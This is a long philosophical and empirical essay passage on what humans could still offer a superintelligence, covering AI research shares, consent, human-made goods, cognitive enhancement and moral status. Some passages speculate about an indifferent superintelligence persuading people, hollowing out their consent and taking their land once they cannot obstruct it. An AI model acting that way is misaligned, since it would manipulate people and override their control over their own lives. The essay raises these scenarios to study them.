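When searching is this expensive, a hint can be worth far more than the two-judge model suggests. Suppose 20 approaches look equally promising, only one works, and testing each costs $15 million. Trying them in random order takes 10.5 attempts on average. A person who can pick the right one saves 9.5 of those attempts, or about $140 million, even if that person could never have carried out the proof. The hint is worth nothing if the machine can rank the approaches just as well. The hint also has to be given only once.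 Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's approach was already public, so OpenAI's agents could use it without either of them taking part.

Aaronson credits both people and AI with crucial contributions to the Navier–Stokes proof. But he doesn't expect anyone will ever need him to prove a theorem again, and thinks that if he proves another, it will be for enjoyment or instruction. Choosing which problems deserve the effort is a separate matter (see "Contributions that do not depend on being cleverer").

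### How much research the models do alone

Most everyday research is routine, so famous proofs are a poor guide to it. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) estimates that, when its researchers gave agents tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the agents finished 46% without help in October, up from 23% in March. Success ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

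People remain necessary at these rates because research tasks depend on one another. If a project consists of three tasks and the agents finish each 46% of the time, they will finish all three unaided only about 10% of the time, and somebody will have to step in for the rest. At a 95% success rate per task, the agents would finish 86% of projects alone, so the need for people could fall quite suddenly as reliability improves.

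In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic's own models produced the ratings and may have overstated Claude's role, but they would probably have done so in February too, so the growth is more convincing than the level. By this measure, people still led or shared the lead in about three-quarters of the work, but their share had fallen by a quarter in six months.

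### Whether a superior mind would want our variety

People might remain useful because they think differently, as the philosopher Neil Levy argues in *The Earthling's Secret Weapon* (2016). In his view, humans owe their success less to individual intelligence than to cumulative culture, the stock of techniques that each generation inherits and improves. Groups improve this stock by arguing. People are bad at finding faults in their own theories but good at finding them in other people's, so a group with varied opinions catches mistakes that a uniform group would miss. An AI that wanted the benefits of such arguments would have a reason to keep people alive, and in good enough conditions to keep thinking about questions that interested the AI.

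Levy's examples include the Burke and Wills expedition, which crossed Australia in 1861. Aboriginal people gave its members cakes made from the seeds of a plant called nardoo. The explorers saw these people as inferior and refused further help, so they gathered and ground the seeds themselves, but they didn't roast the seed cases first. The food filled their stomachs but depleted their vitamin B, which probably hastened their deaths.

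The story shows that the better-equipped party can still have something to learn. But the explorers lacked information, not intelligence, and an AI system can now read about roasting nardoo. Levy accepts that AIs could absorb most of human culture from books and journals, so his argument depends on people continuing to disagree with AIs in useful ways. He also accepts that AIs might simulate the variety they need, though he thinks using real people could be more efficient.

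The two-judge model is a way to test that reply. Suppose a machine builds a second one that is just as accurate but reasons somewhat differently, so that their errors have a correlation of 0.9. Averaging the two cuts the variance by 5%. An independent person with errors ten times as large cuts it by only 1%. The second machine's errors would need a correlation of 0.98 with the first's for it to help as little as the person does. If the person's errors are only twice as large, the person cuts the variance by 20%, and the second machine could match that only if the correlation were as low as 0.6. Levy himself expects people to be more valuable to AIs if people don't fall too far behind them.

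But adding more machines helps only up to a point. If the errors of every pair have a correlation of 0.9, averaging any number of machines' answers still leaves at least 90% of a single machine's error variance, because the machines share blind spots that people may not have. If AI is as "strange" as Chilson and Schwitzgebel think, a person's view could be useful no matter how many machines had already agreed.

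A crowd gives a better outside opinion than one person, since some individual errors cancel out. Suppose each person's errors are ten times the machine's and independent of them, and any two people's errors have a correlation of 0.1. Adding the average opinion of everyone on Earth would then cut the variance of the machine's errors by about 9%, while adding the average opinion of a hundred people chosen at random would cut it by more than 8%. Different questions might call for different people, so a superintelligence might want more than a hundred to choose from, but it would still get nearly all the benefit of human variety from a tiny fraction of humanity.

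## Contributions that do not depend on being cleverer

A person's second opinion is worth less as the machine becomes more accurate. But people could also offer things whose value has little to do with accuracy. You don't have to be clever to know that your knee hurts, to agree to an operation or to turn up at a friend's wedding. It is less clear who, apart from other people, would want these things.

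### What people know about themselves

A superintelligence that wanted to help people would have to find out what they like. It might also be interested in them as the product of nearly four billion years of evolution. People have this information without having to reason it out, but a more intelligent mind might be able to predict it.

Language models can already predict people's survey answers fairly well. In 2024 Joon Sung Park and colleagues had an AI interview more than a thousand Americans for two hours each, then had language models answer a long social survey as each person would. The models' answers matched the real ones about 69% of the time. When the same people retook the survey two weeks later, they matched their own first answers only 81% of the time. Some of those changes were probably slips, but others suggest that people had no settled opinion and made one up when asked,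 in which case there was no opinion for a model to predict beforehand.

The models also needed the interviews. Any prediction about people has to start from evidence that people supply, though a better predictor needs less of it. Suppose a superintelligence is 95% sure that a town wants a bridge, and a wrong decision would waste $10 million. Finding out for certain is worth up to $500,000, which would easily pay for a referendum. If it is 99.99% sure, finding out is worth at most $1,000, which probably wouldn't pay for one.

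Knowing your own tastes may not even help you please people like yourself. In *Creative destruction*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) had 296 people redesign basic computer games with an AI coding agent, giving it three rounds of instructions and testing the results. A language model redesigned the same games with a single instruction and no testing. The participants then said how much of their bonus they would pay to play a redesigned game instead of the original. On average, they offered 47 cents for the AI's games and 37 cents for the human ones.

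The designers and the buyers were the same people, so the designers could have consulted their own tastes. Another 180 designers, all creative professionals, also lost to the AI by 0.16 standard deviations. Buyers even rated the AI's games as more creative. Before seeing the AI's ideas, the amateurs had expected to beat it by 9 cents and the professionals by 17 cents.

People played these simple games for about a minute, so the result may not extend to novels. But it suggests how an AI can learn what people enjoy without asking them, by training on the large amount they have written about games. Those writers did contribute something, but a machine can copy their work any number of times without going back to them.

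Biological information is just as easy to copy. A person's genome differs from a reference copy at around five million places, which might take 20 megabytes to record. Recording everyone's differences would take about 160 petabytes, which a large data centre could hold. With a full enough record, a superintelligence would need living people only to find out what they did next, and it wouldn't need many of them. A random sample of 10,000 people, or one in 800,000, is enough to estimate world opinion to within about one percentage point.

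### Purposes and consent

Even if a superintelligence correctly predicted that a town wanted a bridge, somebody would still have to decide that the bridge was worth having. The computer scientist Mark Braverman argues in *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap* (December 2026) that mathematicians are in the same position as the townspeople.

When proofs were hard to find, mathematicians seldom had to say what made a theorem important. It mattered if it settled a famous problem or got past a famous obstacle. Machines can now get past such obstacles on demand, so mathematicians have to decide directly which questions are worth people's time. Most theorems have no direct practical use, and Braverman holds that their significance comes from the value people assign to them. Changing the standard is therefore not dishonest. If someone discovered how to make gold and its price collapsed, nobody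 would accuse appraisers of moving the goalposts. A machine can help people explore and evaluate mathematics, but it can't decide what matters to them. People are "the ultimate reference point, not a runner being chased", so machines can't overtake them.

Braverman is right about where much of the value of pure mathematics comes from, but the argument protects mathematicians less than it seems to. People could be the reference point and still want theorems without caring who proves them. András Juhász of Oxford comes close to this view in Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026). Juhász thinks the goal is to enlarge public knowledge and understanding, whether people or AI make the discoveries, and that problems shouldn't be kept unsolved to protect a familiar way of working. *Mathematics of the Future* (Etingof and Gerovitch, 2026) puts more weight on people's own ability to develop,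 understand and communicate mathematics.

The mathematician Sarah Hart, in *Reports of my death have been exaggerated* (2026), compares research to climbing a mountain. A helicopter would get you to the top faster, but standing at the top isn't the goal. That is true for the climber, but an injured person waiting at the top would rather have the helicopter. Mathematics has people in both positions, and under Braverman's argument they would have to decide whose purposes should count for more.

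This contribution also depends on people keeping up their judgment. Braverman says a community is a credible reference point only when many of its members are doing the work, and wants numerate people throughout industry and government so that somebody can question what the machines produce. Mathematicians have mostly learned to judge theorems by trying to prove them. If they learn from a superintelligence instead, it will influence what they find interesting, and they may end up valuing whatever it tends to produce.

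The difference between knowing what people would choose and having the right to choose for them is clearest in medicine. When a patient is unconscious, doctors often ask a relative what the patient would have wanted. David Shalowitz and colleagues reviewed the research in 2006 and found that relatives and other stand-ins guessed correctly 68% of the time. Annette Rid and David Wendler have proposed a statistical "patient preference predictor" to help, and in 2024 Brian Earp and colleagues suggested training a language model on the patient's writing.

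If such a program were right 99.9% of the time, it would be a great help with unconscious patients, but a surgeon would still have to ask a patient who was awake. Consent is something the patient does, and it changes what the surgeon may do. Without it, cutting the patient open is usually an assault. A correct prediction that the patient would agree doesn't give the surgeon permission, just as a correct election forecast doesn't put anyone in office.

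Asking patients lets them change their minds and leaves the decision with the person who has to live with it. This benefits the patient and anyone who respects the patient, though a surgeon who respected nobody would see it only as a delay. If only results matter, asking seems fussy, because it would change what happens to only one patient in a thousand.

People seem to want the final say, even over work they are glad to hand over. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) asked 289 American adults about 45 tasks that an AI agent might do for them. In their written answers, participants often wanted the AI to do much of the work while they supervised it or kept the final decision. They were more willing to hand over travel and communication tasks than those involving their physical or mental health. They were also less willing to automate a task if they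 expected to lose some fulfilment by not doing it themselves.

They were thinking of today's AI, and they may stop checking its decisions once checking hardly ever changes anything. A superintelligence couldn't supply someone else's consent, but it might choose and describe its offers so well that people almost never refused, which would make their consent a formality. Whether a wiser mind could be entitled to overrule them is a separate question (see "Whether greater intellect gives greater worth or a right to rule").

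### Goods valued for who made them

Parents put a child's drawing on the fridge because their child drew it, and they wouldn't swap it for a better drawing by a machine. In *What will be scarce?* (2026), the economist Alex Imas defines the "relational sector" as the part of the economy where goods and services are valued partly for the human involvement in them. Imas expects scarcity to move there as machines make other things abundant. Fortune (2026) cites the record 159 million people who went to Live Nation's shows in 2025 as evidence that this is already happening in live music. But attendance can rise for many reasons, and the figure doesn't show that AI was one of them.

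Experiments can isolate the effect of a human maker by changing only what people believe about who made something. *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty*, by Raj, Berg and Seamans, reports 16 experiments on creative writing with 27,491 participants. People rated writing lower when they believed an AI had written it or helped write it, largely because it seemed less authentic. Ratings fell by 6.2% on average, according to Michigan Ross, Berg's business school.

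People can rate a story lower when they know an AI wrote it, yet offer about as much money and time to read it. In *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, Abel and Johnson (2025) gave 654 Americans the first part of a short story that GPT-4 had written in the style of the author Jason Brown. Half believed Brown had written it, and the other half knew it came from an AI. Participants were asked how much of a 50-cent bonus they would give up to read the ending, and how long they would spend copying out text for it. The two groups' average offers differed by only 0.2 cents and about two seconds, but those who knew an AI had written the story then rated it 0.28 standard deviations lower.

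More than a third of the participants said they would pay more for human writing, but even among them the label made no significant difference to what they offered. This is a reason to be wary of surveys such as *Struggle Premium* (2026), in which 72.9% of respondents said they would pay more for creative work made by people.

Conlon and Schwardmann also found no human premium in their games market. Buyers who didn't know who had designed each game offered 6.8 cents more for the AI's games, and buyers who did know offered 6.0 cents more. That 0.8-cent difference could easily be chance. Telling some buyers that their money would go to the human designer made no difference.

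The results for music are more mixed. Friedrichsen, Schwarz and Clement (2026) report an experiment from 2024 in which listeners preferred AI-generated songs to human ones, but were less willing to pay for them once they knew an AI was involved. Willingness to pay fell mainly among pop listeners. In another of their experiments, which used only electronic dance music, telling people about the AI did not lower their evaluations.

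Part of the explanation may be that people hear some music as a message from somebody. Music Business Worldwide's *Listeners engage less deeply with music labeled as AI* describes research in which Wu and Holmes told listeners that a person or an AI had composed a piece. When listeners thought the composer was an AI, they imagined fewer and less engaging stories, whoever had really composed it. They seemed to think the composer had less to communicate.

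But people are bad at telling whether a person made a work. *Beauty Is Human* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) analysed an online test in which 11,123 people judged whether a person or an AI had made each of 50 pictures. People judged their own favourite picture to be human-made 76.6% of the time, while everyone else judged the same pictures to be human-made 54.6% of the time. The gap was similar for AI-made pictures. Even among the people most hostile to AI art, 47% chose an AI-made favourite.

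A painting by a superior mind would not be a person's work, but people could evidently believe a person made it and love it partly for that reason. Human makers therefore need buyers who care whether a person made a work and have a way to check.

Some of the premium people pay for human-made work may be for owning something that others can't have. According to Antoine Buteau's notes on Imas's research, making an artwork exclusive raised people's bids by 44% if a person had made it and by less if an AI had. A superintelligence could also sell limited editions, so exclusivity alone would not keep people in business.

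These experiments mostly concern finished works by strangers, so they are a poor guide to gifts and sport. Spectators go to a race to watch the running. People still follow Magnus Carlsen's games although the chess engine Stockfish would beat him, and a superintelligence couldn't supply a Carlsen victory either. Similarly, a present it gave you would not be from your sister.

Care is partly a service and partly a relationship, and machines are already good at some of the service. In 2025 Joanna Cavalier and colleagues at Duke University showed about 1,450 members of a patient panel replies to medical messages. The patients were more satisfied with AI-drafted replies than with human-written ones, by about 0.3 points on a five-point scale, and the AI replies also made them feel more cared for. Telling patients that a reply came from an AI lowered their satisfaction slightly, but by less than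 that difference, so they put some value on a human author but more on a good reply.

Whether any of this work would pay enough to live on also depends on the price of everything else (see "Whether such minds would gain by trading with people").

### Company and recognition

A friend who spends the evening with you has given up other ways to spend it, so you can tell that you matter to them. A mind that can hold a million conversations at once gives up almost nothing by talking to you. It could be a wittier and more patient companion than any friend, but its attention would be weaker evidence that it cared.

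People do get comfort from machines. Julian De Freitas and colleagues found that talking to an AI companion relieved loneliness about as much as talking to another person. Their experiments measured how people felt soon afterwards, not whether they had anyone who would visit them in hospital.

People value understanding more when they think it comes from another person. In nine studies with 6,282 participants, published in 2025, Matan Rubin and colleagues had AI systems reply to people's accounts of emotional experiences. Participants found the replies more empathic and supportive when they believed a person had written them. The effect came mainly from replies that expressed shared feeling and care, where it matters whether the writer has ever felt something similar.

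Recognition means being acknowledged as someone who counts, and its value depends on who gives it. The philosopher G. W. F. Hegel illustrated this in 1807 with the story of a master and a bondsman. The master forces the bondsman to defer to him but gets little satisfaction from it, because he doesn't regard the bondsman as an equal whose opinion is worth having. If a superintelligence wanted admiration but looked down on people, it might find their admiration just as empty.

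Two friends who regard each other as equals don't have this difficulty. A much cleverer third party wouldn't change what they think of each other, though it might change how much they care about each other's opinions. A mathematician who could get a superintelligence's opinion of a proof might lose interest in a colleague's. But for some kinds of praise, the colleague's own experience of struggling with hard problems and getting stuck matters more than whether their judgment is right.

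### Minds that do not care about people

What a superintelligence would want from people depends on how it cares about them, if it does. One that wanted people to be satisfied, but didn't mind who made the decisions, would want to know their tastes and might not seek their consent when it felt sure what they would choose. One that respected them as people would also want their consent. Only one that was fond of them would place much value on their company.

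A mind that cared nothing for people might still find some of this useful for a while. Knowing what people want would help it persuade them, and their consent would be worth getting as long as their refusal could cause it trouble. Both reasons would disappear once people could no longer help or obstruct it. It could also hire singers to entertain other people, if those people still owned something the mind wanted. Its curiosity about an evolved species might last longer, but good records and a small population would mostly satisfy it.

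People would still be worth just as much to one another. If they kept enough land, energy and freedom, they could go on playing football, looking after their parents and arguing about which theorems are beautiful, whether or not any machine was interested. But this would give them little to bargain with if an indifferent mind wanted the land. Pointing out how much they had to offer wouldn't win that mind over either, because most of it would matter to the mind only if it already cared about them.

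## Whether enhanced people would close the gap

People could try to catch up with a superintelligence instead of hoping that it would value them as they are. Cognitive enhancement means raising human intellectual ability by genetic, medical or electronic means, and its everyday forms are weak. An extra year of school raises IQ by 1 to 5 points, according to a 2018 analysis by Stuart Ritchie and Elliot Tucker-Drob. Stimulants such as methylphenidate help healthy people slightly on some tests, until the dose wears off. Average IQ scores also rose by about 3 points a decade for much of the twentieth century (*SRG 4*, another set of notes for readers of Bostrom's *Superintelligence*), but that rise may be ending. Larger gains would have to come from genes, electrodes or computers.

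### Choosing among embryos

A couple using in vitro fertilisation (IVF) often has several embryos to choose from. A laboratory can take a few cells from each, read the DNA and calculate a polygenic score, which adds up the tiny effects of many genetic variants to predict a trait. Compared with picking an embryo at random, picking the one with the highest score for intelligence raises the child's expected IQ by

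gain = i(n) × s

- i(n) is how many standard deviations the best of *n* embryos lies above their average. It is 0.56 for two embryos, 1.54 for ten, 2.51 for a hundred and 3.24 for a thousand.
- s is the standard deviation of the predicted IQs of one couple's embryos. If the score explains a fraction R² of the variation in IQ, s = 15 × √(R²/2). The 2 is there because scores vary only half as much among siblings, measured by variance, as in the whole population.

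Shulman and Bostrom's *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* (2014) used an s of 7.5 points, which would require a score that explains half of all the variation in IQ. No such score existed then or exists now. Shulman and Bostrom expected selection to have significant but probably not drastic effects over the following 50 years.

Existing polygenic scores predict IQ better among strangers than among siblings. Parents who carry favourable variants also tend to have more money and education, so a score partly predicts the kind of home a child grows up in. A couple's embryos would all grow up in the same home, so only accuracy within families matters when choosing among them. *Polygenic score prediction within and between sibling pairs* tested this with about a thousand pairs of non-identical twins in England and Wales. The correlation between score and adult ability was 0.30 among unrelated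 people but only 0.15 within the pairs.

In *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, the geneticist Sasha Gusev estimates from a large study of siblings that even an ideal score of this kind would explain about 14% of the variation in IQ. The table compares the 2014 figures with the formula's results for Gusev's maximum and for the twin study.

| Embryos | 2014 table | Gusev's ceiling | Score in the twin study |
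|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.2 points | 2.2 | 0.9 |
| 10 | 11.5 | 6.1 | 2.4 |
| 100 | 18.8 | 10.0 | 4.0 |
| 1,000 | 24.3 | 12.9 | 5.2 |

Polygenic scores are improving. In Lin and Plomin's *Charting the cognitive development of children using adult ‘polygenic g scores’* (2025), they explained 12% of the variation in ability among young adults. If half of the correlation between score and ability survives within families, as it did in the twin study, choosing the highest-scoring of ten embryos would add about 3 IQ points. Gusev's ceiling may also be too low, because short intelligence tests are noisy. If 40% of the variation in test results were noise, an ideal polygenic score would explain 23% of the variation in ability itself, and choosing among ten embryos would add nearly 8 points.

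Few couples have ten embryos to choose from. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* (Branwen, 2016) puts the usual number at around five, and some of those fail to implant or miscarry. Choosing among ten embryos using the best genetic score of the time was expected to add about 3 IQ points, but the gain fell to 0.39 and 0.68 points when Branwen modelled two groups of real patients. *What Genetic Testing Can (and Cannot) Do* (Porneso, 2026) explains that scores also work less well for people without European ancestry, because most of the underlying studies used Europeans.

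Companies sell the service anyway. Nucleus Genomics projects a difference of 14.3 IQ points among ten embryos, but Radar Digital's *Nucleus Genomics offers embryo selection by estimated IQ* points out that this compares the highest-scoring embryo with the lowest. By the company's own method, the top embryo would score 7.2 points above an average one. Nobody has yet followed children chosen this way to see how they turned out. In December 2025 the American Society for Reproductive Medicine concluded that the evidence did not support the accuracy, safety or clinical value of such screening.

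### Editing, and breeding in the laboratory

Producing more embryos soon adds little. The online essay *How to Make Superbabies* puts the gain at 10.5 points with 100 embryos and only 11.5 with 200, and concludes that larger gains require a better technique.

Gene editing could in principle add favourable variants that neither parent has. But editing has to change the variant that causes the effect, while a polygenic score can use any marker that children tend to inherit along with it. Porneso notes that almost all the markers lie in stretches of DNA with no known function. If each correct edit added a fifth of an IQ point, a gain of 15 points would take 75 correct edits, or 225 edits in all if only one marker in three were the real cause. By comparison, doctors in Philadelphia who treated a baby's rare metabolic disease with a custom-made therapy in 2025 were correcting a single letter of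 DNA. In SynBioBeta's *Herasight Develops Genetic Tests for Embryos That Can Reduce Disease*, Jonathan Anomaly of Herasight, which tests embryos, says that editing many genes at once "may be quite a few years away". Herasight benefits if customers believe this, but independent scientists describe the same obstacles.

Iterated embryo selection would repeat the choice over several generations without waiting for anyone to grow up. EA Forum's *Iterated embryo selection* lists four steps:

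1. Read the embryos' DNA and keep the ones with the best scores.
2. Take stem cells from those embryos and turn them into eggs and sperm, which should take six months at most.
3. Combine the eggs and sperm to make new embryos.
4. Repeat.

Shulman and Bostrom estimated that ten rounds of choosing the best embryo in ten would add up to 130 IQ points. With the score from the twin study, ten rounds would add about 24, before allowing for diminishing returns. Nobody can yet reliably make eggs or sperm from human stem cells, which the method requires. In 2022 the median forecast for the first birth from such eggs or sperm was 2033. If researchers began then and spent five years on ten rounds, the resulting children would finish their training as scientists in the 2060s.

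The same 2014 table put the ultimate limit on genetic gains between 100 and 300 IQ points. As a rank, an IQ of 300 means one person in about 10^40, so there would be nobody to compare that person with ("Whether any scale can measure the gap"). Some people also suspect that skull size and nerve speed limit human thought, so that scores of 250 and 300 would reflect the same ability. Others reply that breeders have produced maize with far more protein than any natural plant, and that its protein content is still a meaningful measurement.

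IQ has no natural unit like the gram, but parts of some IQ tests do, such as how many digits you can repeat backwards. If the average is five and each standard deviation of IQ adds two-thirds of a digit, someone with an IQ of 300 should manage about 14. This predicts only how well they would remember digits. In a well-known experiment around 1980, an ordinary student trained himself to repeat some 80 digits in order and became no better at anything else, so the link between remembering digits and general intelligence can break down well outside the normal range. It makes more sense to predict particular skills than to argue about what an IQ of 300 would mean.

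### Connecting brains to computers

A brain–computer interface reads signals from the brain, usually through implanted electrodes. These interfaces already help paralysed people a great deal. In 2023 Francis Willett and colleagues at Stanford decoded a woman's attempts to speak at 62 words a minute, although about a quarter of the words were wrong. A team in California later reached 97% accuracy at about half that speed. Ordinary conversation runs at around 160 words a minute, so a healthy person would have communicated faster by talking than by using either interface.

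Faster electrodes might not help much, because thinking is slow too. Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister estimated in 2024 that people who are typing, talking or playing fast video games produce only about 10 bits of information a second, and argued that thought runs at a similar pace. An H100 chip can exchange up to 900 gigabytes a second with other chips, about 700 billion times as much. This overstates the difference, because much of the chips' traffic is repetitive, but no plausible correction would remove it.

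An interface could still give you instant access to a machine's answers, but a phone already provides most of that benefit. If the machine does the thinking, connecting it to your brain doesn't make its work yours. The same wouldn't be true of a deeper connection in which the machine took over parts of your reasoning, but nobody knows how to build one.

### Copying a brain

Whole brain emulation would mean scanning a brain in enough detail to simulate it on a computer. It would make thinking faster before it made it better, because copying a brain requires much less understanding than improving one. Engineers could reproduce the connections between neurons without knowing why they make somebody good at algebra. Once the simulation worked, they could run it on faster hardware. At a thousand times normal speed, an emulated mathematician would do 20 years of thinking in about a week. Engineers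 could also run many copies at once, which would produce what Bostrom calls collective superintelligence. To improve the quality of the thinking, somebody, perhaps the emulations themselves, would have to work out what to change.

Simulating a human brain is the only one of these routes that could match machines for speed, and it is probably the furthest away. In 2024 scientists published a complete wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. A human brain has 86 billion, roughly 600,000 times as many. A wiring diagram also leaves out some of what a simulation would need, such as how strongly each connection works.

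### Smarter people to build safer machines

Enhanced people might be very useful without ever matching a superintelligence, if they could work out how to make one safe before anyone built it. Yudkowsky and Soares argue for this in *Why would making humans smarter help?*, a page on their book's website. They focus on alignment, the problem of getting an AI to have the goals its makers intend.

They think the problem is solvable but beyond today's researchers, who can't reliably tell a real solution from one that only looks right, much as alchemists were repeatedly sure they were about to make gold. Researchers also couldn't safely hand the problem to an AI, because any AI clever enough to solve it would be dangerous, and nobody could check its answer. But people a step or two beyond Einstein or John von Neumann might catch themselves rationalising, and expect an idea to work only when it would.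 They would also have essentially the same brains and emotions as everyone else, so nobody would have to invent good motives for them.

The weakest step in the argument is the one from intelligence to self-knowledge. Isaac Newton had one of the best minds in history and spent decades on alchemy. In a 2012 study, Richard West and colleagues found that people with higher cognitive ability were no better at noticing their own biases. Yudkowsky and Soares could correctly reply that neither case involves anyone cleverer than Newton, but they would still have no evidence for this step.

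Small average gains would at least produce more people with very high IQs. Among a million children with an average IQ of 100, about 32 would score above 160. If the average rose by 6 points, about 160 children would. But those children would still be within the range people already reach. Going beyond von Neumann would probably take iterated selection or editing.

The obvious objection to enhancement is that it would take too long. A child conceived now would be ready for research around 2052. At the recent pace, the length of task that AI can finish would double twice before the child was born. Yudkowsky and Soares accept this objection. They say that enhancement is no plan for surviving 2028 or 2032, and that it can't run alongside AI development because the enhanced researchers would need years or decades to do their work. They want governments to shut down frontier AI companies first.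 Their proposal therefore depends on a ban that lasts for a generation. During that time, a government that expected its rivals to cheat would have a growing reason to cheat as well.

Smarter people might also make things worse, as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, admitted in *New Paper* (2013). A more intelligent humanity might be wiser about AI, but building a powerful AI is easier to divide among many researchers than making one safe, so more clever people could speed up the dangerous work more than the safety work. Without a ban, this seems a serious risk, since most clever people who go into AI have worked on making it more capable.

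### Agar's case against radical enhancement

The philosopher Nicholas Agar objects to very large enhancements even if they work. In *Humanity's End* (2010) he defines radical enhancement as raising important abilities far beyond what is possible for human beings today. He argues that some experiences are valuable to us as humans and might mean nothing to the beings we would become. Parents who enhanced themselves this much might no longer care about the marriage or the friendships that had made them want a longer and cleverer life.

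*Truly Human Enhancement* (2013) adds Agar's argument that extreme enhancement would make achievements mean less to us. When you watch somebody win a marathon, you can imagine what the last few miles feel like because you have been out of breath yourself. A being that ran the distance in five minutes would be a better runner, but you couldn't put yourself in its place. If we only want the result, we can use a tool, as astronomers use telescopes instead of enhancing their eyes. Agar accepts moderate enhancement, so choosing among ten embryos would fall well within his limits.

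Growing up poses a problem for Agar's argument. A six-year-old can't imagine caring about mortgages or Victorian novels and would probably be sad to hear that she will lose interest in her dolls, yet nobody thinks she should stay six. Agar can answer that adults remember childhood and that growing up is part of the human life he wants to protect. But gradual enhancement might preserve memories and friendships just as well, especially if a person's friends were changing too. His argument is much stronger against a sudden change, or one that only some members of a family can afford.

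Agar's point about tools also removes one of the main reasons for radical enhancement. If machines will prove the theorems anyway, people don't need to become superhuman to have them proved. They might still want enhancement so that they can understand the proofs, since tools can't do that for them.

### Whether the contribution would still be human

If a woman whose parents chose her from ten embryos proved a theorem, it would be a human achievement, since her parents might have had the same child by luck. The same seems true of someone with 75 edited genes, who would have grown up, gone to school and struggled with the problem like anyone else. If someone proved it using a brain-computer interface, whether it was a human achievement would depend on who had the ideas, as it does now when a mathematician works with Claude.

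Emulations are harder to classify. A copy of your sister would remember your childhood and might be the only one who could apologise for something she did then. But if there were a thousand copies, one could spend an evening with you without the others giving anything up, and her company might mean less to you for the same reason that a machine's company does. Whether she would have your sister's rights is a separate question (see "Whether greater intellect gives greater worth or a right to rule").

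It might matter little to unenhanced people whether the minds that surpassed them were enhanced humans or machines. They would find a proof by someone 130 points above them about as hard to follow as one by a machine, and they would have no better claim to be needed. But because the enhanced person might be a relative, such as a granddaughter, they would have a better chance of being loved.

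## Whether greater intellect gives greater worth or a right to rule

A granddaughter 130 IQ points above you might love you and still believe that her life mattered more than yours, or that she should make your decisions. These are separate beliefs. A judge can send you to prison without being worth more than you, and a superintelligence could likewise have a right to rule people who were its moral equals. It could also matter more than people do without having a right to give them orders.

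### Thresholds and degrees

On a threshold view, everyone who passes a certain line has the same moral status, however far past it they are. Followers of Immanuel Kant usually draw the line at the capacity to act for reasons and answer for what you do. In 1971 John Rawls compared people with unequal abilities but equal status to points inside a circle, which are all equally inside it even though some are nearer the centre.

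On a graded view, status rises with mental capacity, so a chimpanzee counts for more than a mouse and a mouse for more than a worm. The scale could continue past human beings, so a mind with greater capacity than a human's could count for more than a human.

A being can have more to lose than another without having a higher status. The philosopher Peter Singer holds that equal interests deserve equal weight, whoever has them. Suppose a person has 40 years left to live, and a digital mind that thinks a thousand times as fast would have 40,000 years' worth of experience in that time. If experience is what matters, Singer's rule would imply that we should save the digital mind first, even though its interests get no extra weight.

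Intellect alone might also give a being no moral status. Most philosophers think a being has interests of its own only if it can experience something, and a superintelligence might not. An unconscious machine could outthink every human and still matter no more for its own sake than a calculator does. The arguments below assume that the more intelligent mind is conscious.

### The argument from animals

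1. People have a higher moral status than other animals.
2. They have it because of their greater mental capacities.
3. A superintelligence would exceed people in those capacities by as much as people exceed animals.
4. So a superintelligence would have a higher moral status than people.

If the argument is sound, such a mind might be free to experiment on us for its own health, as we experiment on mice.

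Singer rejects the first premise. A blog post in The New Atlantis disputes something close to the second, arguing that ranking people by general intelligence has no logical connection with ranking them by worth. Eugenicists a century ago assumed there was a connection and argued for sterilising people with low IQ scores. The post is right about IQ, since hardly anyone thinks a person who scores 130 counts for more than one who scores 100. But defenders of the second premise usually mean broader capacities, such as planning a life or telling right from wrong. The third premise needs a scale that meaningfully measures the distance between minds, and nobody has a good one.

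Allen Buchanan accepts that people rank above animals but denies that it follows that far more intelligent beings would rank above people. In a 2009 article on moral status and enhancement, he argued that people have their status because they can give reasons, respond to them and hold one another to account. In his view, anyone who can do this is a person, and being better at it doesn't make someone more of a person. He also found it hard to see what a status above personhood would consist of.

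Buchanan warned that enhanced people might wrongly believe they had a higher status and act on that belief. He also pointed out that equal status doesn't guarantee equal rights. For example, we regard an adult with advanced dementia as a person, but we don't let them sell their house.

Jeff McMahan is less confident about the threshold. In *The Ethics of Killing* (2002) he defended a two-tier view, on which killing any person is equally wrong because all persons are owed the same respect, while the wrongness of killing an animal depends on how much the animal loses. But the capacities that make someone a person come in degrees, and in 2008 he asked why a small difference at the threshold should matter enormously when a large difference above it doesn't matter at all. He found no satisfying answer and admitted that the belief in human equality has disturbingly weak foundations. He also took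 seriously the possibility that minds far above ours would have a higher status, which would mean there is a second threshold above ours.

Nicholas Agar thinks there is probably a moral status higher than that of persons. In a 2013 article he observed that we already recognise several levels: stones have no moral status, animals that can feel have some, and persons have more. He argues that it would be a remarkable coincidence if the levels ended with us. Our failure to describe a higher one is little evidence against it, because a mouse couldn't describe personhood either. If beings who reasoned much better than we do sincerely concluded that they had a higher status, Agar thinks they would probably be right.

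Agar's series is too short to prove much, and some series end. For example, a child becomes an adult, but there is no higher legal status for an adult to reach. His point about better reasoners is harder to dismiss, although those reasoners would have a large stake in the question they were judging.

Agar concluded that it would be wrong to create such beings, not that we should give way to them. Researchers killed enormous numbers of monkeys to develop the polio vaccine, and most people think the benefit justified it. A higher being facing a similar emergency might be justified in sacrificing us, and we couldn't count on being compensated. Agar sees a serious risk to people in creating higher beings and no loss to anyone else in not creating them, because beings that don't exist can't complain that nobody created them. This objection is separate from his worry about what people would give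 up by enhancing themselves ("Whether enhanced people would close the gap").

### Nozick's visitors

Robert Nozick raised the problem in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), where he summed up one common attitude as "utilitarianism for animals, Kantianism for people". On this view, you may sacrifice one animal to save five, but you may not do the same to a person. Lucius Caviola and colleagues tested this in 2021 and found that people were more willing to approve of harming a few animals to benefit many than of doing the same to humans.

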